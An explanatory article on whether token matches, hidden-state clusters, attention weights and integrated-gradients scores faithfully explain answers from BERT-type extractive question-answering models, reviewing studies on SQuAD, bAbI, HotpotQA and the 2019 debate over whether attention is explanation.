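# Faithfulness of token-matching explanations in extractive question-answering models

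## What does a token-matching explanation claim?

In extractive question answering, a user provides a question and a passage, called the context, and the system answers by copying a stretch of the passage. Researchers built large datasets for this task to measure machine reading comprehension. People now use language models in much the same way to get answers from documents, web pages and transcripts.

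Since the answer is part of the text, an obvious way to explain it is to point to the words of the context that match the question. The match may be in the wording, in the vectors that the model computes for each word, or in attention, the mechanism that mixes information from one word into another. Researchers have argued since at least 2019 about whether such a match shows what the model relied on.

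The example used throughout comes from the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*; Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), for which crowdworkers wrote more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages and highlighted the answers. The question is "What is a common punishment in the UK and Ireland?" and the answer is "detention". The passage's first sentence calls detention "one of the most common punishments in schools" and lists the UK and Ireland among the countries that use it. The remaining sentences describe what detention involves, such as staying after school or writing "a punishment essay". Only the first sentence is a supporting fact, meaning a sentence needed to answer the question correctly. Van Aken, Winter and colleagues (2019) used the example in a layer-by-layer study, *How Does BERT Answer Questions?*, and remarked that word matching and entity resolution are enough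 to solve it.

### How a BERT-type model picks out an answer

The model in that study was BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced in *BERT* (2018). A tokenizer first splits the question and context into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In McCormick's worked example in *Question Answering with a Fine-Tuned BERT*, "340M" becomes "340" and "m". BERT takes in the tokens as a single sequence, with the question first, then a separator, then the context. Each token starts out as the sum of three learned vectors, which represent the token, its position, and whether it belongs to the question or the context.

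The sequence then passes through a stack of layers, 12 in the smaller version of BERT and 24 in the larger. Each layer gives every token a new vector, called the token's hidden state at that layer, which has 768 numbers in the smaller version and 1,024 in the larger. By the middle of the stack, the hidden state of "detention" represents much more than the word itself, because each layer has mixed in information from the other tokens.

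Attention does the mixing. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, made it the core of the transformer, the design that BERT and most later language models share. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head turns the vector of every token $i$ into a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ by multiplying it with learned matrices. The attention weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$, and the head's output for token $i$, are

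$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}}}{\sum_m e^{\,q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j .$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. For all tokens at once, this is the usual formula

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V .$$

In each head, the attention weights from one token sum to one, so each weight is a share. The head multiplies each weight by the value vector of the token it applies to, so a large weight on a token with a small value vector may contribute little. The layer then joins the outputs of its heads and runs each token's result through a small feed-forward network. The smaller BERT has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, so a single run produces 144 attention weights from "Ireland" in the question to "Ireland" in the passage.

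Picking the answer takes very little extra machinery. Fine-tuning adds just two new vectors, a start vector $S$ and an end vector $E$. If $T_i$ is the final hidden state of token $i$, the probability that the answer starts there is

$$P_i^{\text{start}} = \frac{e^{S\cdot T_i}}{\sum_j e^{S\cdot T_j}},$$

and the same formula with $E$ gives the end. The model scores the span from $i$ to $j$ as $S\cdot T_i + E\cdot T_j$ and returns the highest-scoring span with $j \ge i$. Training raises the log-probability of the correct start and end. These are probabilities of positions, not of words. "Detention" occurs three times in the passage, and each occurrence gets its own score.

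$S$ and $E$ are the same for every question, and the final step never compares the question with the passage. The question can therefore affect the answer only through what earlier layers have written into the hidden states of the passage's tokens. Somewhere in those layers, information must pass from "common punishment in the UK and Ireland" to "detention", which is why people look for matches. The formulas do not show which of the many visible links carried it.

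### Writing the answer instead of pointing to it

Models of this type are still in use. *Improving Answer Extraction in Context-based Question Answering Systems Using LLMs* (2026) describes encoders with the same start and end prediction. But Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) note in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* that the dominant design today is the decoder-only model. Such a model writes text one token at a time, and each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. To do extractive question answering with such a model, a user puts the document and the question in the prompt, often with an instruction to answer in the document's own words.

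Generative models have no built-in way to refer to a part of their input, as Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026) point out in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*. Users instead have the model copy the whole text with tags around the span, give the span's position as numbers, or write out the span for a program to find in the text. Searching for "detention" would return three matches, with no basis for choosing among them. Semin and colleagues found tagging the most robust method across four span-labelling tasks. Training also helps with copying. *Causal Connections* (2026), on question answering over financial texts, reports that fine-tuning on up to 2,000 examples significantly reduced hallucinations.

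A BERT-type model with a span head can return only words from the passage. Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) note in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* that a generative model can answer from the context, from its parametric memory (what it learned in training), or from a mixture of the two. A current model might well answer "detention" without the passage, so finding the word in the passage does not show that the model took it from there.

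Prompt order also matters in decoder-only models. If the document comes before the question, the document's tokens cannot attend to the question, so their hidden states are the same whatever the user asks. The question and answer tokens then have to retrieve the relevant information from the document. In BERT, by contrast, the question can directly change the vector of "detention".

### Three kinds of match on one example

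A token match is a link between a question token and a context token. The simplest kind links identical words. "Common", "UK" and "Ireland" all occur in both the question and the first sentence of the passage. "Punishment" is also in the question, but the first sentence has only the plural, and the exact form occurs only in the last sentence, in "punishment essay". A strict word matcher would therefore link "punishment" to the last sentence, which does not answer the question.

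Questions in this dataset often share only some of their wording with the passage, partly by design. Rajpurkar and colleagues encouraged crowdworkers to use their own words and disabled copying from the passage. They checked 192 examples by hand and found that the question differed from the passage in wording or syntax in every one. A baseline that chose answers mainly by word overlap reached an F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) of 20%, compared with 86.8% for people. This result is for one crude matcher and does not show how much a neural model relies on word overlap when it is present.

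Tokens can also be matched by how close their hidden states are. Van Aken and colleagues took the hidden states of all tokens at one layer and plotted them in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the vectors vary most. At one of the later layers, the tokens of the detention question cluster with those of the first sentence. Because two tokens can appear close together in the plot even when their 768-dimensional vectors are far apart, the researchers also ran a clustering algorithm, and its results agreed with the plots.

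The meaning of closeness is less certain. *VisBERT* (van Aken, Winter and colleagues, 2020), which presents a web tool built on the same method, explains that there is no reference for what positions in these vector spaces mean, so it treats distance as a sign of a semantic relation. This is only a working assumption, though a reasonable one. The tool also fits a new projection for every example and layer, so distances in different pictures are not comparable.

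The remaining kind of match is high attention. Van Aken and colleagues published no attention weights for the detention question, so this example is invented. While updating "Ireland" in the question, one head gives 0.6 of its weight to "Ireland" in the passage. A diagram that shows this as a thick line between the two words depends on someone choosing that head from 144 and choosing to show attention from question to passage rather than the reverse. The line seems to record the model looking something up, but another choice, or an average over all heads, could give quite a different picture of the same run.

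### Present, used, or decisive

An analyst who highlights the first sentence as the explanation of "detention" could be making at least three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

The most modest claim is that the hidden states contain information that links this sentence to the question. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from the hidden states. A successful probe shows that the information is present. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of work on model internals, that this does not show that any later step of the model uses it.

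Saying that a model *used* information is a stronger claim than saying that a probe can find it there. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues showed how much the two can differ. They trained linear probes on BERT's final hidden states, removed the directions the probes found, and repeated this until no probe did appreciably better than guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words. A probe could tell whether a token began a phrase 85% of the time, against 59% for always guessing the more common label, yet removing that information left word-prediction accuracy almost unchanged (94.0% before, 94.2% after). Removing fine-grained parts of speech, which a probe could identify about equally well (89.5%), reduced word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. Across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy did not predict how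 much the removal impaired word prediction.

The size of the part-of-speech effect is somewhat uncertain, because removing the same number of random directions already cut accuracy to 56.5%, and *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found the original removal method less precise than two newer ones. The experiment also tested word prediction, not question answering, but its main lesson still applies. Being able to read information out of a hidden state is weak evidence that the model uses that information.

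Van Aken and colleagues claimed more than this supports. They wrote that the vectors make it possible to tell "which facts a model considered important", which is a claim about what information the model uses. The closeness of dots in a plot is evidence, at best, that the information is present in the vectors.

The analyst might instead mean that the answer would change if the matched words changed. But a model can use a word even when changing it would leave the answer the same. "UK" and "Ireland" point to the same sentence, and either might be enough to find it. The answer stays the same when either word is deleted from the passage on its own, so neither seems to matter, though the model may have used both. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that tests of this sort systematically miss redundant causes, and that redundancy is very common in neural networks. Some networks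 contain backup attention heads that take over when a researcher switches off the main one. For the same reason, Barez and colleagues warn that an unchanged result after a removal does not prove that the model made no use of what was removed. By that standard, Elazar and colleagues' conclusion that BERT does not use phrase boundaries in predicting words is somewhat too strong.

A claim about the effect of changing words must also specify which words change and what replaces them. If we replace the two country names with "Canada" and "Mexico", a careful reader would say that the passage no longer answers the question. A BERT model trained on the first version of the dataset cannot give that response, because it has to return a span, and "detention" is still the most obvious punishment in the passage. For the second version, which includes unanswerable questions, Devlin and colleagues let the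 model select a special token at the start of the sequence to indicate that there is no answer. Replacing "detention" with "suspension" may well change the model's answer, but that tells us little about whether the country names helped the model find the original one.

### Faithful and plausible

The standard terms for judging an explanation come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects "the true reasoning process of the model". An explanation can have either without the other.

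Token matches are especially likely to look plausible for the wrong reason. Anyone asked to justify the answer "detention" would underline the first sentence, so a picture that links the question to that sentence looks right. It would look just as right if the model had picked "detention" because the word comes near the start of the passage, or because it occurs three times. When the answer is correct and the supporting sentence shares words with the question, the explanation is plausible almost entirely because of the text, not because of how the model chose its answer.

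This is why Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness. People cannot tell by looking whether an explanation is faithful; if they understood the model that well, they would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out comparison with human-provided labels, which would include the supporting facts that annotators mark, because these record what a model *should* have relied on. Showing that users do better with the explanations does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust its answers, even though none of the highlights would show how the model reached them.

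They are equally wary of models labelled "inherently interpretable", and treat the label as a claim that needs the same checks as any explanation added afterwards. Their example is attention. In 2017, Vaswani and colleagues suggested that self-attention could yield more interpretable models as a "side benefit", and others went on to treat attention as inherently interpretable. By 2020, several studies had cast doubt on that view.

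Jacovi and Goldberg also proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation is an approximation, so a critic can always find an input on which it and the model diverge. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given kind of input. Highlights might be good enough for film reviews but poor for question answering, or good enough for questions like the detention one but poor for those that need information from two sentences.

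Degrees of faithfulness are useful only if someone says how to measure them, because otherwise no result could count against an explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) accepts the graded view and adds that a check must be able to refute the explanation. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) goes further by setting two conditions for faithfulness. The explanation's scores must predict the effects of a stated set of interventions within a stated tolerance, and the model's training must have covered that kind of intervention. The second condition is there because a model that has never seen a sentence with missing words may react to the gap itself.

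For the detention example, this would mean naming the edits in advance and checking whether the highlighted words predict how far the probability of "detention" falls. This can be tested directly, unlike a claim about "the true reasoning process". However, the definition covers only whether the answer would change, so with redundant words like "UK" and "Ireland", an explanation could pass while missing something the model used. Other researchers use other proxies for faithfulness, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the results can vary by task or model.

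## What do matches between question and context inside BERT show?

Van Aken and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on three question-answering datasets. They analyzed its hidden states because other researchers had begun to dispute the value of attention weights.

Besides SQuAD, they used two very different datasets. HotpotQA has 112,000 questions that require information from several parts of a long text, and bAbI is a set of 20 artificial tasks with a vocabulary of about 230 words. They used the smaller BERT for SQuAD and bAbI and the larger one for HotpotQA. HotpotQA contexts average 900 words, but BERT accepts only 512 tokens, so the researchers cut the distracting sentences by a factor of 2.7. They also left out yes/no questions.

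BERT outscored an older baseline model on SQuAD (87.9 to 77.2) and bAbI (93.4 to 42.0). On HotpotQA with distracting sentences, it scored only 56.8, below the baseline's 66.0, so the HotpotQA findings come from a model that often got the answer wrong.

### Four phases and one failure

Van Aken and colleagues randomly sampled correctly and incorrectly answered test questions and plotted the hidden states at each layer. They report the same four phases in all three datasets.

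In the early layers, tokens group by topic. At layer 2 of the detention example, school words form one cluster and country words another. In the middle layers, the groups depend more on the passage's content, and "detention" and "schools" join the countries that use this punishment. In later layers, the question's tokens cluster with those of the first sentence, which is the match that is supposed to explain the answer. In the last layer, most clusters dissolve and "detention" is separate from all the other tokens. Fine-tuning more or less guarantees this final phase, because the span head can only select an answer whose vector differs from the rest.

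The question in the bAbI example is "What is Emily afraid of?" The passage begins with "Wolves are afraid of cats," and the fact that Emily is a wolf appears five sentences later. In the middle layers, the tokens "Emily" and "wolf" cluster together. In later layers, the question's tokens cluster with the sentence about wolves and cats.

The best evidence for taking these matches seriously comes from a SQuAD question that BERT got wrong. BERT answered "lectures", and the question's tokens had clustered with the sentence containing that word, while the true supporting fact did not stand out. The match therefore fit the model's answer rather than the supporting fact. When BERT had little confidence in a wrong answer, the phases did not appear, and most tokens stayed in a single group.

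Based on observations like these, van Aken and colleagues claimed that the vectors show which facts the model treated as important, and that this "helps retracing decisions". In the "lectures" example, this would mean that BERT went wrong because it matched the wrong sentence. But the plot would look the same if BERT chose "lectures" for some other reason and the cluster formed without influencing that choice.

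### Other reasons for tokens to cluster

The plots are a fairly weak starting point. The researchers tried three ways of reducing the vectors to two dimensions and kept principal component analysis because it gave the most distinct clusters. K-means, the clustering algorithm that agreed with the plots, always returns the number of groups the user asks for, and the researchers chose that number to match what they saw. Its agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. They also don't report how many questions went through the four phases.

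Another plot in the same study suggests a different explanation. Van Aken and colleagues coloured the tokens of a SQuAD passage by sentence, and at layer 7 tokens clustered with others from their own sentence. They took this as a lasting effect of the position information that BERT adds to each token at the start. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) suggest another possible cause in *On Identifiability in Transformers*. They estimated how much each input token contributes to each hidden state in BERT and found strong mixing, mostly from nearby words. A token's own share shrinks with every layer, although it usually remains the largest single contribution. Neighbouring tokens could therefore become similar because they take in information from the same nearby words.

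If whole sentences cluster anyway, it remains only to explain why the question lands near one sentence and not another. In the two examples that the study presents in most detail, the three-sentence detention passage and the bAbI example, the matched sentence comes first and shares words with the question. The first sentence is also the closest to the question in BERT's input, because the question precedes the passage. Position, shared wording and relevance therefore all favour the same sentence, and the plots cannot separate their effects. Moving the supporting sentence to the end of the passage would have been an easy way to check the effect of position.

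The bAbI match is also incomplete. Working out what Emily fears requires the fact that Emily is a wolf, yet the question's tokens do not cluster with the sentence that states it. Van Aken and colleagues describe the matched sentence as the decisive one and attribute the link between "Emily" and "wolf" to the previous phase. They may be right, but an explanation based on the match alone would leave out half of the model's reasoning.

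The study's comparison with GPT-2, an early generative model, raises a similar doubt. On the same question, GPT-2 separated out the relevant sentence but also "Sheep are afraid of wolves", which has nothing to do with Emily, and it did not set "cats" apart as BERT did. GPT-2 still scored 99.9 on bAbI, so a model can evidently answer these questions accurately without a final phase that clearly separates the answer from the other tokens.

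### The same plots with a misleading sentence

Albilali, Al-Twairesh and Hosny (2021), in *What does BERT learn from Arabic machine reading comprehension datasets?*, used the same kind of plot on AraBERT, a BERT model trained on Arabic text, after adding an unreadable sentence to each passage. They made these sentences, for instance, by shuffling the words of the question together with those of a random sentence that did not contain the answer. People can easily ignore such a sentence, but AraBERT's F1 score fell by 32% on average over four datasets, and from 81.7 to 62.9 on the Arabic part of TyDi QA, a multilingual dataset. F1 fell by only about 9% when the added sentence mixed a random sentence with the answer's words instead of the question's.

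Albilali and colleagues then plotted one example, a question asking when Kevin De Bruyne joined Manchester City. The correct answer is 2015, but with a distractor at the start of the passage, AraBERT answered 2012, a year in the distractor. At layer 7, the question's tokens lay among the distractor's tokens and far from the supporting fact. The researchers concluded that the model answered wrongly because it had not found the supporting fact, which is also how van Aken and colleagues would explain the error.

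Their plot of the original passage does not fit this account. AraBERT answered that version correctly, even though the question's tokens were far from the supporting fact at layer 7 there as well. On this example, then, AraBERT did not need a layer-7 match to answer correctly, and the lack of one cannot distinguish the wrong answer from the right one. The match could still have formed at another layer, and one question proves little. It is also no surprise that a sentence built from the question's own words ends up near the question.

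### What the supporting-fact probe can tell

Besides using plots, Van Aken and colleagues trained a probe, a small neural network, to tell whether a sentence was a supporting fact for a given question or irrelevant to it. For each layer, they pooled the hidden states of the sentence's tokens into one vector and gave it to the probe. On SQuAD and bAbI, the probe did better with each successive layer, so the later hidden states contain information about which sentences are relevant to the question.

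On SQuAD, however, the researchers counted the sentence containing the answer as the supporting fact. The later layers have to make the answer token recognisable to the span head, so a probe could find the right sentence by picking up this signal, without detecting any match with the question. The probe's score would then rise through the layers in any model that answers correctly.

HotpotQA avoids this problem because its annotators marked the supporting sentences separately, but the results are poor. In the first five layers, the probe gave every sentence the more common label, which was enough for a decent score. Later layers did not reach high accuracy either. The curve was also close to that of a BERT without fine-tuning, which had never learned to answer questions, so what the probe detected was not a trace of how BERT reached an answer.

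Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a probe can easily find information that does not help a model with its task. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense could not help. A probe still recovered tense from one model's sentence vectors with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% after training on an equally large set with mixed tenses. Guessing would give 50%. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the models started with. With random starting vectors, accuracy for this type of model dropped to 61.4%.

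These networks predate BERT, but BERT is also extensively pretrained, and most of the information the HotpotQA probe found could come from that pretraining. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews this and other shortcomings of the method.

Van Aken and colleagues found some indirect evidence that fine-tuning adapts hidden states to the task. Question type (whether a question asks for a person, a place, a number and so on) became easier to read from BERT after training on SQuAD, but harder after training on bAbI, where the form of the answer leaves little need for it. This makes it more likely that the SQuAD model uses question type. However, fine-tuning on HotpotQA did not make question type easier to read, and the researchers did not test the effect of removing this information.

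More recent work on other models supports this caution. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe that detects whether a language model represents a statement as true. The study split the model's hidden states into many separate features and switched off selected ones. The features most closely aligned with the probe were often not the ones that affected the model's behaviour. Switching off features chosen for both alignment and activity changed the behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as when they were chosen for alignment alone.

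### The experiment that would have settled it

Van Aken and colleagues did not remove or alter a supporting fact to see whether the answer changed. Their later web tool lets users add distracting facts and watch both the answer and the plot, but the paper presenting it includes no systematic test.

To show whether BERT used a match between question and context, a test has to disturb the match and leave the answer in place. Deleting the matched sentence would not show this, because in SQuAD that sentence usually contains the answer, so BERT would have to answer something else whether or not it had used the match.

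A researcher could first replace the picture with a score, such as the average cosine similarity between the question's tokens and each sentence's tokens in all 768 dimensions, at a layer chosen in advance. Computing this score for several hundred questions, with the order of the sentences shuffled, would show whether the question is still similar to the supporting fact when that fact is no longer next to it. The researcher would then remove the directions at that layer that bring the question and the matched sentence together, and let the remaining layers run. If BERT relies on the match, this should lower the probability of its original answer much more than giving an unmatched sentence the same treatment or removing equally many random directions.

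The random control helps show whether a drop in accuracy comes from losing the targeted information. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* reports a repeat of the part-of-speech experiment in which the original method cut word-prediction accuracy to 14.6%, but removing equally many random directions cut it to 4.9%, so the drop could not be attributed to the loss of part-of-speech information. With one of the newer methods, which needs to remove far fewer directions, accuracy fell to 65.4%, against 93.9% for the random control. The researchers also put the correct labels back and checked that accuracy recovered, which would be a sensible last step for the matching experiment too.

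The "lectures" error would allow an even sharper test. If BERT went wrong because the question matched the wrong sentence, moving the question's vectors towards those of the right sentence should correct the answer. If BERT still answered "lectures", the cluster would look more like a by-product, though a backup mechanism inside the model could also explain the result.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, ran a similar experiment on very small transformers. The models learned to close nested brackets of different types, which requires matching each closing bracket with the right opening one. Probes could recover how deeply a bracket was nested and how far apart two brackets were in the nesting structure. Removing the directions the probes found barely affected accuracy. Blocking the attention link to the matching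 bracket reduced accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for a random link.

These models depended heavily on one kind of match but largely did not need other information that was equally easy to find in their hidden states. The result may not carry over to BERT, since the models had only two layers with one head each and the task depends on finding a single token. However, further tests suggested that the readable directions have some influence on attention.

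Researchers still use similarity between hidden states to explain a model's answers. *TokenShapley* (2025) uses it to trace the words of a language model's answer to context tokens. According to *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026), *TokenShapley* measures this similarity by cosine distance in the final layer.

### Scoring words with integrated gradients

A different approach measures how much each word contributes to the answer, without comparing words with each other. Ramnath, Nema and colleagues (2020) did this for every layer of a 12-layer BERT in *Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA*. They used integrated gradients, a method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017).

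A gradient measures how much the output changes when an input changes very slightly. It can be zero even for an input that matters a great deal. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although the output would be 0 without $x$. Integrated gradients instead add up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline input $x'$, which stands for the absence of information, to the real input $x$. For a model output $F$, the score of input $i$ is

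$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The integral is ½, and multiplying by $x - x' = 2$ gives a score of 1, the full change in the output. In general the scores add up to the difference between the two outputs:

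$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

Sundararajan and colleagues justified the method by properties like this one rather than by experiment, because they could not think of an empirical test that would distinguish a flawed attribution method from a flawed model or from side effects of altering the input.

Ramnath and colleagues treated the vectors entering a given layer as the input and the rest of BERT as the function $F$. Their baseline was a vector of zeros, and they approximated the integral with 50 steps. Each word's score was the length of its vector of integrated gradients, rescaled so that the scores of all passage words sum to one. They then took the five highest-scoring words at each layer and counted how many belonged to the answer, lay within five words of it, or also occurred in the question. Besides SQuAD they used DuoRC, whose passages are longer, at about 500 words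 on average. Selected layers give these percentages:

| Layer | SQuAD: answer | SQuAD: near answer | SQuAD: in question | DuoRC: answer | DuoRC: near answer | DuoRC: in question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.0 | 9.5 | 22.9 | 35.1 | 27.5 | 17.9 |
| 3 | 30.4 | 11.1 | 19.6 | 34.4 | 25.8 | 18.9 |
| 6 | 31.3 | 11.9 | 15.3 | 35.3 | 27.1 | 15.8 |
| 9 | 34.6 | 13.4 | 10.2 | 41.3 | 17.9 | 8.0 |
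| 10 | 34.3 | 13.4 | 10.6 | 43.9 | 15.9 | 5.6 |
| 11 | 34.6 | 13.7 | 12.0 | 44.4 | 33.7 | 6.0 |

Ramnath and colleagues concluded that BERT first finds the part of the passage that shares words with the question, then focuses on the answer and the words around it. The share of question words falls by about half on SQuAD and by two thirds on DuoRC, which fits this conclusion. But answer words outnumber question words even at layer 0. The share of words near the answer fits the conclusion only on SQuAD. On DuoRC it drops from 31.1% at layer 7 to 15.9% at layer 10, then doubles in the last layer.

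This account also places the matching at a different depth. Van Aken and colleagues find that the vectors of the question and its supporting fact become close in the third quarter of the layers, after the integrated-gradients scores of shared words have dropped. The findings are compatible because the two methods measure different things. Information from "Ireland" in the passage could move to other tokens early on, and the vector at "Ireland" would then matter less, regardless of which vectors it was close to. But this also means that neither method alone can show at which layer BERT matches the question with the passage.

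The scores themselves are limited evidence of matching. Each score is for a single position, so a high score for "Ireland" in the passage does not show that BERT linked it to "Ireland" in the question. Brunner and colleagues found that in later layers, the vector at each position also contains much information from the surrounding words. Ramnath and colleagues used the length of each vector, which discards the sign of the contributions. As a result, a word that counted against the answer could rank as high as one that supported it, and the scores no longer add up to the change in the output.

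For "how many" and "how much" questions, the share of a passage's numbers that made the top five rose from 5.6% at layer 0 to 15.5% at layer 11 on SQuAD, and from 12.9% to 22.6% on DuoRC. One might expect the opposite from van Aken and colleagues' phases, with BERT considering rival numbers early and dropping them later. BERT still answered 87.35% of these questions exactly right on SQuAD. Some of the rise may come from the answer itself, which is a number and gains weight in later layers, because the ratio as described does not exclude it.

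In one example, a question about how many times the Broncos had appeared in the Super Bowl, the answer "eight" was very close to "four", another number in the passage, in every layer's plot. Ramnath and colleagues could not find the layer where BERT distinguished them. Two tokens can evidently be close together in such a plot even when the model treats them quite differently.

An independent, unpublished replication attempt confirmed part of the study. Its BERT models performed similarly, with F1 scores of 88.5 on SQuAD and 50.7 on DuoRC, compared with 88.7 and 54.8 in the original. As in the original, the share of question words fell, from 22.5% to 10.4% on SQuAD and from 24.0% to 8.7% on DuoRC, and the share of numbers rose.

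The replication's figures for the other words were very different from the original's. On SQuAD, words near the answer made up about a third of the top five at every layer, compared with 9% to 14% in the original. On DuoRC, they made up 9% to 13%, and answer words stayed at 12% to 13%, whereas in the original they rose from 35% to 44%. The replication prepared DuoRC differently and used fewer examples, which may account for some of these differences. The decline of question words is better supported than the growing role of words near the answer, which is doubtful.

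The same group later tried to use the scores to explain single answers. In *A Framework for Rationale Extraction for Deep QA models*, Ramnath, Nema and colleagues (2021) blanked out the highest-scoring words of a SQuAD passage one by one until the model's answer became wrong, and took the blanked words as the rationale for the answer. BERT's rationales contained only 7.2% of the words on average, and these were mostly the answer itself. For a question asking what Marie Curie was the first female recipient of, the rationale contained only the words "Nobel Prize".

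People marked the important words for 500 questions, and 94.9% of BERT's rationale words matched theirs when the answer was included, compared with 22.8% when it was excluded. An extractive model can hardly return a word that has been blanked out, so the change in its answer shows almost nothing about how BERT found the original one.

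## Do attention weights show which words a model used?

Unlike an integrated-gradients score, an attention weight belongs to a pair of tokens, and the model computes it while producing every answer. These weights can seem to show which words the model used. In 2019, three pairs of researchers examined this interpretation in models much simpler than BERT and reached different conclusions.

### The dispute of 2019

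Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, worked mainly with a bidirectional LSTM. This is a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a hidden state $h_t$ for each word. A single attention layer sits on top. For question answering, it compares each $h_t$ with a vector for the question, turns the results into weights $\alpha_t$, and passes on the weighted sum

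$$h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t .$$

All the information the model uses from the passage reaches the output through these attention weights, so if attention can explain answers anywhere, it should do so here.

Jain and Wallace first checked whether the weights agreed with two other measures of a word's importance. One was the gradient of the output with respect to the word, and the other was the change in the output after deleting the word, called leave-one-out. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

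The question-answering data came from the CNN dataset and three bAbI tasks. The CNN news articles average 761 tokens, and each answer is one of the anonymised names in the article. The bAbI questions require one, two or three supporting facts, depending on the task. The other datasets below are for classification, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones.

| Dataset | Attention and gradient | Attention and leave-one-out | Attention and gradient, words encoded separately |
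|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| bAbI, one fact | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| bAbI, two facts | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.68 |
| bAbI, three facts | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| Seven classification datasets | 0.07 to 0.49 | 0.06 to 0.47 | 0.60 to 0.79 |

A tau of 0.25 means that two rankings put about 62% of word pairs in the same order, when chance would give 50%. On the two-fact task, the rankings showed no agreement. The last column is for a simpler model that encodes each word independently of its neighbours. Agreement is much higher for this model, but such models answered questions markedly worse.

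Jain and Wallace did not treat gradients or deletions as ground truth for a word's importance. They held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients, so the gradients understate the importance of a word that matters because it changes where the model attends. Still, the gradient and deletion measures agreed with each other considerably better than either agreed with the LSTM's attention.

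In their second experiment, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states and replaced the attention weights. Randomly shuffling the weights often made little difference to the output, even when one word had held most of the attention. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 for classification or 0.05 for question answering. For one negative film review, the model's attention was mostly on "waste". They found weights that favoured "was" instead and left the predicted probability of a positive review at 0.01. They concluded that one cannot say a model made a prediction because it attended to particular words.

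Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test of attention. They asked only whether the weights rank the hidden states entering the attention layer by importance, regardless of how those states relate to the original words. Their four datasets involved classifying topics or predicting review ratings, not answering questions. They set one or more weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and ran the output layer again.

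In 8% to 12% of texts, removing the most attended sentence changed the decision of Serrano and Smith's main recurrent model, while removing a random one did not. In 84% to 90% of texts, neither removal changed the decision. Serrano and Smith suspect that many texts contain several clues, any one of which is enough for the decision, which is the same difficulty as with "UK" and "Ireland". They therefore also removed items in order of estimated importance until the decision changed. For every model that mixed context into its hidden states, ranking by gradients needed fewer removals than ranking by attention at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. They concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance.

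They also traced the likely cause to hidden states that mix information from different words. Recurrent models' decisions often changed only after a large part of the text was removed, while the decisions of models whose hidden states covered only a few neighbouring words changed much sooner. With no mixing at all, attention did about as well as gradients. This fits the last column of Jain and Wallace's results. The weights seem to be much less useful as an explanation when each hidden state already contains information from many words.

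Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations but objected to their replacement weights, which they had picked separately for each text rather than taken from a trained model. In a two-class problem, the model reduces a whole text to one number. Many weightings will give the same number, but one of them may still describe what the model did.

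They also noted that the question-answering results were less damaging. Shuffling the weights on the CNN data tended to disturb the answers. In the printed question-answering examples, the alternative weights moved to another occurrence of the correct word. In the detention passage, this would be like moving from the first "detention" to the third. The answer word would be the same, but a reader looking for the sentence that supported it would get a different one.

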